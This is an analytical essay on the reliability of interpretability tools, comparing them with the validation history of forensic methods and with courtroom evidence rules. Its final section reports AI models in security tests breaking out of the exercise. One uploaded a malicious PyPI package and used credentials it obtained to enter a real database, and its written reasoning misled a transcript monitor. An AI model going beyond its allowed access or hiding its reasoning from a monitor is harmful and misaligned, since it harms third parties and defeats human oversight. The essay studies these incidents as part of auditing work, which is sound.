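They also looked for flaws in their own explanation. When they removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They then removed matching sets of heads from the circuit and the whole model, which should affect the two about equally if the circuit is complete. The circuit passed this test when they chose the heads at random, but when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found gaps as large as 87% of the original logit difference.

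The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model detects repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it prefer the wrong name more often. Adding that sentence raised the rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of "John" instead gave a rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

### How the faithfulness score depends on the ablation

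*Case Study*, an unsigned audit of the indirect-object circuit, points out that nobody reported a confidence interval for the 87%. The choice of method probably matters more. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier projects and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then scored the indirect-object circuit in several ways:

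- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. In the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median was well above 100%, so the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ablating at every position in the sentence, and not just at those outside the circuit, also lowered the score.
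- Taking the average over more corrupted prompts raised it.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. An analyst who averages across prompts before dividing finds that the circuit recovers 2/2.25, or 89%, while one who divides before averaging gets (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%.

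Some of these choices change the question the analyst is asking. In the compiled network that calculates the fraction of "x" characters, one edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, because replacing the position information with zeros makes the network fail, but not under resample ablation, because replacing it with values from another prompt changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with resample ablation, so their algorithms seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

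Something similar can happen in trained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero and resample ablation gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that ablating a circuit supports a claim about that ablation's effect on the prompts tested. The ablation does not yet show that the behaviour has a unique location in the network.

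### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A behaviour may have no unique location in a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. In one network that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

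When the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four tasks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models.

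Researchers have since studied language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes the term "strong" non-uniqueness for cases where two circuits both perform nearly as well as the full model but share few edges. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, other researchers have found such circuits for a single task in large models. In that paper's own tests, alternative circuits were more common when the model was less confident in its answer.

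The search for a circuit also introduces instability, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard traced through three stages in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). An edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt, even when researchers calculate it exactly. They average it over a limited number of prompts, then keep only the edges above a cut-off. An edge just above the cut-off in one sample may fall just below it in another, so a small fluctuation can change the circuit.

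### Mahale's grid of analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much all this would change a conclusion that someone might act on. European Union law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements. The study is the closest so far to an inter-laboratory comparison of an interpretability tool, although one researcher ran every analysis.

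Mahale tested circuit discovery in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object identification task. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, took the options for each from published implementations, and combined them into 18,480 specifications. Before the main run, Mahale registered the analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. One of the seven edge-scoring methods then crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for acceptance. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

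A short program turned each circuit into a statement of where most of it lay in the network (early, middle or late layers) and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale did not use a language model for this because variation in the model's wording would have been mixed up with variation among the circuits.

The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two different specifications lead to different claims. If *N* specifications produced claims and *n_c* of them produced claim *c*, then

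*F* = 1 − Σ *n_c*(*n_c* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

Suppose ten analyses split 4, 3 and 3 among three claims. The sum is 4×3 + 3×2 + 3×2 = 24, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 90, so *F* = 1 − 24/90 = 0.73. This equals the share of pairs that disagree, which is 33 of the 45 possible pairs.

Across Mahale's 7,561 specifications, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim (41.1%) was that a distributed circuit in the early layers was responsible, followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges.

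The table shows how far the flip rate would fall if all analysts agreed on one choice and remained free to make the others.

| Choice everyone makes the same way | Options in the grid | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Way of scoring edges | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
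| Sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The acceptance rule could pick circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges, and about 60% of the circuits had either 10 or 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges can share at most 0.1% of its combined edges with one of 10,000. Such pairs make up about 18% of the total, so they lower the overlap and raise the flip rate.

Mahale therefore removed size from the claim, leaving only the layers, and compared only circuits of the same size. The average flip rate was then 27.1%, still above the plan's 20% threshold. Circuits of 10,000 edges all led to the same claim, and so did those of 5,000, but a circuit of 10,000 edges is almost a third of the network and explains very little. For sizes up to 2,000 edges, claims that included the size wording flipped in 34% to 58% of same-size pairs.

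The discovered circuits still contain information. With size held fixed, claims based on them flipped 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for circuits made of randomly chosen edges. The random circuits had looked more stable before Mahale controlled for size, but only because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component and so always leads to the same claim.

The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m. Discarding specifications also left the sample unbalanced across the four metrics. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops without the circuit, had 13 of its 3,960 specifications discarded, while sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, had 3,083 discarded. More than half of the claims therefore rest on comprehensiveness.

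### The proposed filing rule

Mahale proposes that an analyst should first declare every defensible way to do the analysis, with a citation for each option, and publish the program that turns circuits into claims. The analyst then runs all the analyses and finds the share *π** that reaches the most common claim. The claim is fit to file at tolerance *α* if *π** ≥ 1 − *α*. At a tolerance of 20%, the loosest in the plan, four in five analyses must agree. Here, 41.1% agreed. Agreement was only 72.9% even for a statement to the public that could take just two forms.

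This rule spares a regulator from deciding which method is correct. But a provider could pass by making its claim vaguer, much as a laboratory can pass a comparison by reporting a very large uncertainty. A provider could also restrict the declared analyses to circuits of 10,000 edges, which always agreed in this study. The share also depends on how many variants of each method are on the list, since the grid counts all of them equally. Analysts who agree may still be wrong for the same reason.

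### Whether the variety is harmless

If different circuits do the same computation, it may not matter which one an analyst finds. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words, and varied only how common the words were. They ran ACDC on these models and obtained 75 circuits.

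The circuits for rare words were larger and had different edges from those for common words. However, edges found only in one frequency band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. Their method detected the difference, though it could still have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points on the copying task.

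If Mahale's circuits were also versions of one mechanism, the flip rate would show only which version the settings produced. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right about half the time would agree on about half the prompts by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

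I think Mahale's evidence is weaker than it appears. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, close to guessing if the choice is between two names. Circuits that guess will agree no more than chance whatever the full model does, and a third of the accepted circuits had only 10 edges. A metric that gives higher scores for damaging the model could accept them, because removing a few edges near the output can ruin the answer even though those edges can't produce it alone. Mahale also used gradient-based methods, which Bayat Makou and colleagues had avoided. On their copying task, circuits from one such method recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the larger Pythia models, whereas ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

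At the other extreme, Mahale's largest circuits were right on 95% of prompts and agreed on 92%. The study shows that an analyst's settings can lead to circuits that behave differently, but many of those circuits barely perform the task. It leaves open whether circuits found by different methods work differently when they all perform the task well. A fairer test would include only circuits that can do the task on their own, then repeat both comparisons.

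The "early" and "late" claims may also conflict less than they seem to. In Wang and colleagues' account, the computation runs through much of the network and ends with name movers in the tenth and eleventh of the twelve layers. A tiny circuit might contain only that last step, while a very large one would include many early edges. Both would then partly describe the same process, but a reader of two such filings would have no way to know this.

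Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only needs to predict or control a model's behaviour may not need a unique explanation. But an auditor who monitors a circuit for signs of trouble needs to know about other circuits that could produce the same behaviour. An auditor who watched only GPT-2's name mover heads, for example, could miss the backup heads doing the same job.

### What a standard could fix and what it would hide

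Much of the procedure would be easy to standardize. A protocol could specify the model weights, the prompts and their corrupted versions, the ablation, the metric and the order of averaging. It could also require analysts to test a circuit as they defined it, so that a circuit defined by its edges is tested with only those edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components, when the circuit includes only some of those edges, inflated its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

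If a standard fixed every setting, however, analysts would agree but would not see that another reasonable setting gives a different answer. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to analysts who want to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next. Mean ablation suits those who want only the mechanism that picks the name. Requiring the same ablation for every analysis would leave one of these questions unanswered, so a standard should specify the question first and require results from at least one other ablation.

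Analysts can also agree because their method finds much the same circuit whatever the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were highly consistent, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their task and much less consistent. A standards body that chose the kind of circuit with the best agreement would therefore choose the less task-specific kind.

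Nobody has yet standardized the last step, in which a person looks at 26 heads and decides that some are "name movers". Mahale's study used a program for this step, so it can't show whether two people would describe the same circuit the same way. Analysts may also differ in ways that no list of settings captures. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes studies in which many independent teams analyse the same data. In the one by Breznau and colleagues (2022), the choices the organizers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in results and left 95.2% unexplained. An equivalent study of circuits would give several groups the same model and question, let each choose its own settings and write its own explanation, and then compare the explanations on prompts none of the groups had seen.

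## Fingerprints, firearms and bullet lead in court

An analyst who decides that a group of attention heads are "name movers" is making a judgement, and nobody has measured how often such judgements are wrong. Forensic examiners were in the same position for most of the twentieth century. They compared fingerprints, bullets, hairs and tooth marks by eye and told juries that two samples came from the same source, and they did this for decades before anyone tested how often they were wrong.

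A 1984 US Department of Justice publication called fingerprinting "infallible", and a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was one in every 11 million cases. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* attributes this confidence to the apparent uniqueness of fingerprints, the claims of experienced examiners and the courts' long acceptance of the evidence. Examiners also commonly testified that the method always gave the right answer when applied correctly, which meant that any mistake was the examiner's and could not count against the method.

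DNA analysis undermined this confidence, although it had early problems too. In 1989 a New York court excluded DNA evidence because laboratories had no consistent rules for declaring a match, and scientists then developed reliable ones. By 2016, DNA tests on old cases had exonerated 342 convicted people. Many of their trials had included faulty expert testimony about hair, bullets or bite marks. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that the bureau's examiners could not tell apart under the microscope. In nine pairs, the hairs came from different people.

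### Bullet lead

For at least 25 years the FBI compared the lead in crime-scene bullets with the lead in bullets found in a suspect's possession. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) describes how an examiner took three samples from each bullet and measured the amounts of seven elements, including arsenic, antimony and silver, from the light each sample gave off in a very hot gas. If the amounts in the bullets were close enough, prosecutors could use the match to connect the suspect with the shooting.

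The FBI had commissioned the Council's review in 2002. According to the FBI's own announcement, *National Academy of Sciences Releases FBI-Commissioned Study on Bullet Lead Analysis*, the reviewers considered the instrument the best available for the chemical analysis and the seven elements well chosen, but they wanted better statistics, quality control and testimony.

Schimd reported for the Associated Press that one of their targets was chaining, a way of grouping bullets. Suppose an examiner treats two bullets as alike if their silver content is within 2 units. Bullets that measure 10, 12 and 14 then form one group because each matches the next, even though the first and last differ by 4. A longer chain can link bullets that differ even more.

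The FBI suspended the bullet lead test, spent 15 months revising and revalidating its protocol, and dropped the test for good in September 2005. *FBI drops controversial bullet tests* quotes the main reason the FBI gave: neither scientists nor bullet manufacturers could "definitively attest to the significance of an association" between bullets. A manufacturer can make many bullets from one batch of lead, and nobody could say how many people owned bullets with the same composition. The laboratory had measured the composition of the lead well, but the jury wanted to know whether the bullets had a common origin.

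Undoing the results took longer. *FBI bullet test misses target* (Post, 2005) reported that a New Jersey appellate court had reversed a murder conviction after rejecting the test. The FBI planned to alert about 300 courts and prosecutors that had received positive reports since 1996, according to *FBI abandons controversial bullet matching technique*. In November 2007 it announced another round of outreach after journalists suggested its earlier messages had not been clear enough (FBI, 2007).

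### Bite marks

Bullet-lead analysts could at least measure their samples accurately. Bite-mark examiners compare an injury with a suspect's teeth, which assumes that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records the differences reliably. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) reviewed the few tests of whether they could do it. (PCAST is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House.)

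In a 1975 experiment, two examiners matched photographs of bites in pigskin with models of the teeth that made them. They were wrong 28% of the time with fresh bites and 84% of the time with day-old bites. In a 2010 experiment, certified specialists wrongly named one of three candidates for 17% of the bites that none of the three had made.

In an Australian study, fifteen dental experts judged whether each of six injuries from recent cases was a bite at all. They disagreed about all six, and the most experienced tended to disagree most. One was certain about an injury because scratching a dental model down his or her own arm had left marks that looked just the same. Another thought any number of things could have caused the injury in that image.

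NIST then did its own review and summarized the 2022 draft as finding that bite-mark analysis was not supported by sufficient data. The final version, *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023), reached the same conclusions. Soon afterwards, the body that organizes US forensic standards told its dental subcommittee not to develop standards for recognizing, comparing or identifying bite marks, as *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (Forensic Science, Statistics & the Law, 2023) reports. Such standards would have made examiners' procedures more uniform without giving any reason to believe their answers.

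### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST separated two questions that courts had tended to merge. Foundational validity means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that suit the intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner in a particular case used the method reliably. To show this, she must have a record on realistic tests and make her notes available to other scientists. The evidence must also resemble the samples in the studies, and she must not claim more certainty than the studies support.

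How scientists establish foundational validity depends on the kind of method. In an objective method, such as DNA analysis of a sample from one person, each step follows a precise rule, so scientists can test each step separately. They can also use databases to estimate how rare a DNA profile is, and the chance of a coincidental match is tiny. The remaining errors come mostly from people mixing up or contaminating samples.

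A fingerprint examiner instead decides for herself which features of a smudged print matter and how much similarity is enough. Nobody can test those steps separately, because no written rule specifies them. PCAST therefore required black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many pairs of samples whose true sources the organizers know. The testers deliberately ignore how examiners reach their answers and measure how often the answers are right. This differs from Latour's black-boxing, which happens when users stop asking how a method works.

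PCAST wanted these studies to use samples as poor as those in real cases, and to keep the answers from everyone who deals with the examiners. It also wanted the organizers to fix the analysis in advance and have no stake in the outcome, and more than one group to do such a study. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) said that neither experience nor certification can substitute for testing. Studies suggesting that every fingerprint is unique can't either, because they don't show whether an examiner can tell two similar prints apart.

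### Why a court should hear the upper bound

A false positive here is a declared match between samples from different sources. If examiners make none in 100 independent tests, it would be misleading to tell a jury that the error rate is zero. A method with a true false positive rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of making none in 100 tests, because (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. With only ten tests, a method with a true rate of 26% would have about the same chance.

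These figures are upper 95% confidence bounds, and PCAST wanted juries to hear them because underestimating the error rate can help to convict an innocent person. The bound also gives a field a reason to run larger tests, since 1,000 tests without a false positive would lower it to 0.3%. Because it is the highest plausible rate, a jury should hear the best estimate too. The bound accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of tests, so an unrealistic study can still produce a very low one.

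### Two studies of fingerprint examiners

The first large black-box study appeared in 2011, more than a century after fingerprints entered criminal investigation. Scientists at the FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research organization, assembled 744 pairs of prints. Each pair had a latent print, left accidentally on an object, and a clean print from a known finger. The prints came from different people in 224 of the pairs. To make these pairs difficult, the researchers searched for the latent prints in the records of 58 million people and used one of the closest wrong matches.

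Each of 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs. They made 6 false positives in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, a rate of 1 in 604 with an upper bound of 1 in 306. They also failed to match about 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger. About seven months later, 75 of the examiners judged some of the pairs again, including four of the pairs that had produced false positives. They made no false positives in 476 conclusive comparisons.

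The Miami-Dade police completed the second study in 2014. They did not search a database for lookalike prints, which should have made the task easier, yet examiners made 42 false positives in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The researchers thought 35 errors might be clerical, such as writing an answer in the wrong place, but could not be sure. Without those 35, the rate falls to 1 in 137. However, a clerical error can also send someone to prison, and PCAST objected to removing errors after seeing the results.

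PCAST concluded that fingerprint analysis was foundationally valid but made more errors than most jurors would expect. Mock jurors in one experiment estimated the error rate at 1 in 5.5 million. The two studies' rates differ by a factor of 25, far more than their confidence bounds allow for, so it makes little sense to speak of a single error rate for fingerprint analysis. In a palm-print study described in *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, 226 examiners gave false positives at a rate of 0.7% and missed 9.5% of true matches.

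PCAST's wording, "1 error in 306 cases", is easy to misread. The figure is the proportion of comparisons between different people's prints that examiners called matches. The proportion of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how often police submit the wrong person's prints. Suppose a method has a false-positive rate of 2% and finds 90% of true matches. If 900 of 1,000 comparisons involve different people, examiners will declare 18 false matches and 90 true ones, so one declared match in six is wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 involve different people, examiners will declare 2 false matches and 810 true ones, so about one in 400 is wrong.

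### Firearms and the closed-set problem

Firearms examiners compare the tiny marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. PCAST found a design flaw in most of the many studies showing that examiners were almost perfectly accurate. Examiners received a set of bullets and reference samples from a few guns, and the gun that fired each bullet was always among them. Someone who paired each bullet with the most similar reference would get everything right. In a real investigation, examiners may have no sample from the right gun. The director of the US Defense Department's forensic centre compared such tests to a Sudoku puzzle, in which the first answers help to fill in the rest.

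The centre therefore paid the Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory in Iowa, to run a proper black-box study. Each of 218 examiners received 15 separate problems. In each problem, they compared a cartridge case with three others test-fired from a single gun. In ten of the 15, the case had come from a different gun.

| Study | False positives among conclusive comparisons | Rate | Upper 95% bound |
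|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI and Noblis | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, four studies with the right gun always present | 2 of 10,207 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |
| Firearms, Miami-Dade, right gun sometimes absent | 4 of 192 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21 |
| Firearms, Ames | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

Error rates were roughly 100 times higher when the right gun could be absent. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 errors. Those five were wrong on 40% of the roughly 50 wrong-gun problems they judged between them, while everyone else made two errors in more than 2,100. A juror who hears the average rate, "1 in 66", therefore learns little about the examiner who is testifying. The usual formula for the bound on the error rate also treats every answer as independent, so it understates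 the uncertainty when a few people make most of the errors.

In 2016, PCAST concluded that firearms analysis fell short of its standard for scientific validity because only one well-designed study existed. Researchers have since tested another 173 examiners on 8,640 difficult comparisons. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports false-positive rates of 0.66% for bullets (95% interval 0.31% to 1.42%) and 0.93% for cartridge cases (0.55% to 1.57%). About four in five examiners made no errors, and a small number again made most of the errors.

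### How to score "inconclusive"

Examiners may also decline to decide. In the Ames study they gave 735 "inconclusive" answers to the 2,178 wrong-gun problems, along with 1,421 correct eliminations and the 22 false positives. Analysts can score these answers in three ways:

- leave them out, as PCAST did, which gives 22/1,443, or 1.5%;
- count them as comparisons without an error, which gives 22/2,178, or 1.0%;
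- count them as errors, because the gun was in fact the wrong one, which gives 757/2,178, or 35%.

PCAST defended its choice with an extreme example. If a method gave 990 inconclusive answers and ten false positives in 1,000 tests, reporting an error rate of 1% would be absurd, because every conclusive answer was wrong. PCAST argued that since juries mostly hear about conclusive results, the error rate should cover only those.

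The example is persuasive partly because its method never finds a true match, which a test of its sensitivity would reveal. A jury needs to know how much more often examiners declare a match when the gun is the right one than when it is not. Both frequencies can be calculated with inconclusive answers in the total. PCAST's rule gives a higher false-positive rate, which protects defendants, but it can make a method look worse than it is if examiners mostly answer "inconclusive" when the gun is the wrong one. Some laboratories tell examiners to answer this way by requiring very strong evidence before they eliminate a gun.

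The third option seems too harsh, since "inconclusive" may be the right answer for a damaged bullet. But if inconclusive answers never count as errors, examiners can look accurate by giving them often. In an FBI study, examiners gave inconclusive answers to 97% of the comparisons between bullets or cartridge cases from different guns. They made no false positives in their 18 conclusive answers, but with so few, the upper bound on the false positive rate among conclusive answers is 15%. Studies should publish the count of every answer, including each grade of "inconclusive". *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes the scale firearms examiners use, which has three such grades.

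### Objections, and whether tests predict casework

The FBI (2016) complained that PCAST had invented its criteria and not shown that scientists accepted them. It also rejected the claim that only proficiency testing could show that an examiner applied a method reliably. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents prosecutors, wrote to President Obama with concerns about the report's logic. The Justice Department said that PCAST had ignored numerous published studies that seemed to meet its standard. PCAST asked for them and considered more than 400 papers that 26 respondents had cited. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

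Other critics accepted the value of tests but denied that they were essential. A committee of fingerprint experts pointed out that doctors often rely on experience without firm evidence. PCAST replied that patients consent to treatment and that the law requires expert witnesses, but not doctors, to use proven methods. The committee also worried that black-box studies would use up the money needed to develop objective methods. This objection is stronger, and PCAST agreed that for fingerprints, where studies already existed, the money would be better spent on developing objective methods.

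None of the critics suggested another way to find out how often examiners are wrong. Their best argument is that volunteers in a study may not behave as examiners do at work. The Justice Department argued that the real error rate would be lower, because a second examiner normally checks a match. If each examiner is wrong once in 24 comparisons and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong once in 576. PCAST objected that a misleading print may fool both. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners looked at 15 of the false positives and repeated none. This is encouraging, but with only 15 cases, the upper bound on the rate of repeated errors is 18%.

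Errors in real cases could also be more frequent. In 2004 an FBI examiner was wrongly "100 percent" certain that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon. After seeing Mayfield's prints, the examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven features first marked on the Madrid print. FBI scientists later found that examiners changed their marked features in more than 90% of declared matches. Information about a case can also influence examiners. In 2006 researchers gave five examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had matched in real cases years earlier, but told them that the pairs came from the Mayfield error. Four of the five no longer called them matches.

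Volunteers can also skip questions, and if they skip the comparisons they would have got wrong, the measured error rate will be too low. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* deals with this problem. Volunteers may also be more cautious when they know they are being tested, and *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that little is known about how much similarity examiners require in casework. A laboratory could answer most of these doubts by mixing test samples into its ordinary work without telling the examiners, as PCAST recommended.

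By 2025 some researchers treated foundational validity as a matter of degree. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* assesses how far fingerprint examination has come, and separates research on lifting prints or on matching software from evidence about examiners' decisions. A field can have hundreds of papers on techniques and software but very little evidence about examiners' decisions.

### Rules 702 and 707

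PCAST left judges to decide what juries may hear. In federal courts, the main authority is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's methodology is scientifically valid. The Court suggested asking whether the method has been tested, whether it has passed peer review, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use and whether scientists generally accept it. A method need not meet all of these criteria, so a judge can admit one whose error rate is unknown.

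Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires that expert testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. PCAST equated its term "foundational validity" with the requirement of reliable methods, and "validity as applied" with the requirement of reliable application. An amendment in December 2023 made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. Some judges had been leaving such questions to the jury.

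Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, but a computer's output can reach a jury without an expert testifying. A party offering evidence such as an AI-generated estimate of damages usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic (National Law Review, *Ai Forensic Tools*, 2026). Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales. The judiciary's evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*).

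The proposal has since stalled. Commenters called it too broad, because it might cover location data and surveillance footage, and too narrow, because it would not apply when a party denies using AI. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from experts again on 15 October 2026, and according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software.

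The rule, if the committee adopts it, would not set a minimum accuracy for tools. It would let the other side demand a tool's error rates, training data and validation studies, which vendors of proprietary tools may be unwilling to disclose. If someone offered a reading from an interpretability tool as evidence after an AI incident, the other side could make the same demands. Rule 702 would already apply if an expert presented the reading.

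### Requirements that carry over to any expert method

1. The test should cover the whole decision, including the person who makes it. *Explosive detection canines in the field* extended black-box studies to dogs in 2025 and tested each dog with its handler, because either can cause an error. An auditor reading the output of a sparse autoencoder is in a similar partnership, and the tool's accuracy alone doesn't show how often the two together reach a wrong conclusion.

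2. Some test cases must have nothing to find, and the expert must not know which. Every organism in the Model Organism Lottery had a planted quirk, so an investigator could assume that there was one. That resembles the firearms tests in which the right gun was always present, and may flatter the tools in the same way.

3. Experts should record what they see before they learn what they are expected to find. The FBI made its examiners document a latent print before looking at the suspect's, after the Mayfield error. An analyst who labels a feature after reading the model's misbehaviour is open to the same bias.

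4. Testers should report results for each expert as well as the average, with every inconclusive answer counted and an upper bound on the false-positive rate.

5. The case at hand has to fall within the range that the studies covered. An error rate for clear prints says little about a smudged one, and an error rate from small models with planted quirks says little about a commercial model.

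## Interpretability findings as evidence in investigations, audits and regulation

In 2026, after several of its language models broke into real organizations' computers during security tests, the AI company Anthropic had to reconstruct what had happened. Part of its evidence came from the models' activations.

### The investigation of Claude Mythos 5

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, used the connection to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

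Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed this and two similar incidents on 30 July. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the exercise. It based this on their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, in which the models often called the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew much of that explanation. The company conceded that it should not have relied solely on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

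A test of Anthropic's monitoring software shows how misleading Mythos 5's written reasoning could be. The monitor, a language model that checks transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the chain of thought and about 50% when Anthropic removed it.

Anthropic therefore also examined activations, using two tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary English. The template lens, or T-lens, scores a word by how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before that word in a large body of text. The word "perhaps" gets a high score if the activation resembles those that usually come before it. The table shows the main results for Mythos 5 (first three rows) and for an unreleased research model that broke into another company's system (last row).

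| What the tool picked up | How often | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: words of doubt while Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA: "this is real" while Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| NLA: rationalizing in Mythos 5's answers to investigators | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
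| NLA: rationalizing in the research model's answers | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where the model chose to stop |

In one of the 44 actions, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page. Anthropic checked that the surrounding text did not mention the environment being real, because the NLA might otherwise have been repeating what the model had written. For the last two rows, Anthropic ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted a signal only if at least three runs each found it at ten or more tokens.

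These precautions are sensible, but the rates are hard to interpret without a null. If the NLA wrongly described 4% of honest answers as rationalizing, it would produce about 97 signals among 2,430 honest answers, and Anthropic found 103. Anthropic also points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarize the text. The word "real" is ambiguous too. An engineer might call a database real because it works like one, without judging whether it is part of an exercise.

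The comparison group in the last row may be small. In 225 of 300 answers, the research model indicated that it would not proceed against a real target, but it continued its task in 210 of those 225. If the comparison group was the remaining 15, a signal that appears in 10 of every 210 answers would be absent from all 15 by chance about half the time.

Anthropic calls the activation results inconclusive on their own, but says they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It warns that NLAs can confabulate, producing plausible descriptions with no basis in the activation.

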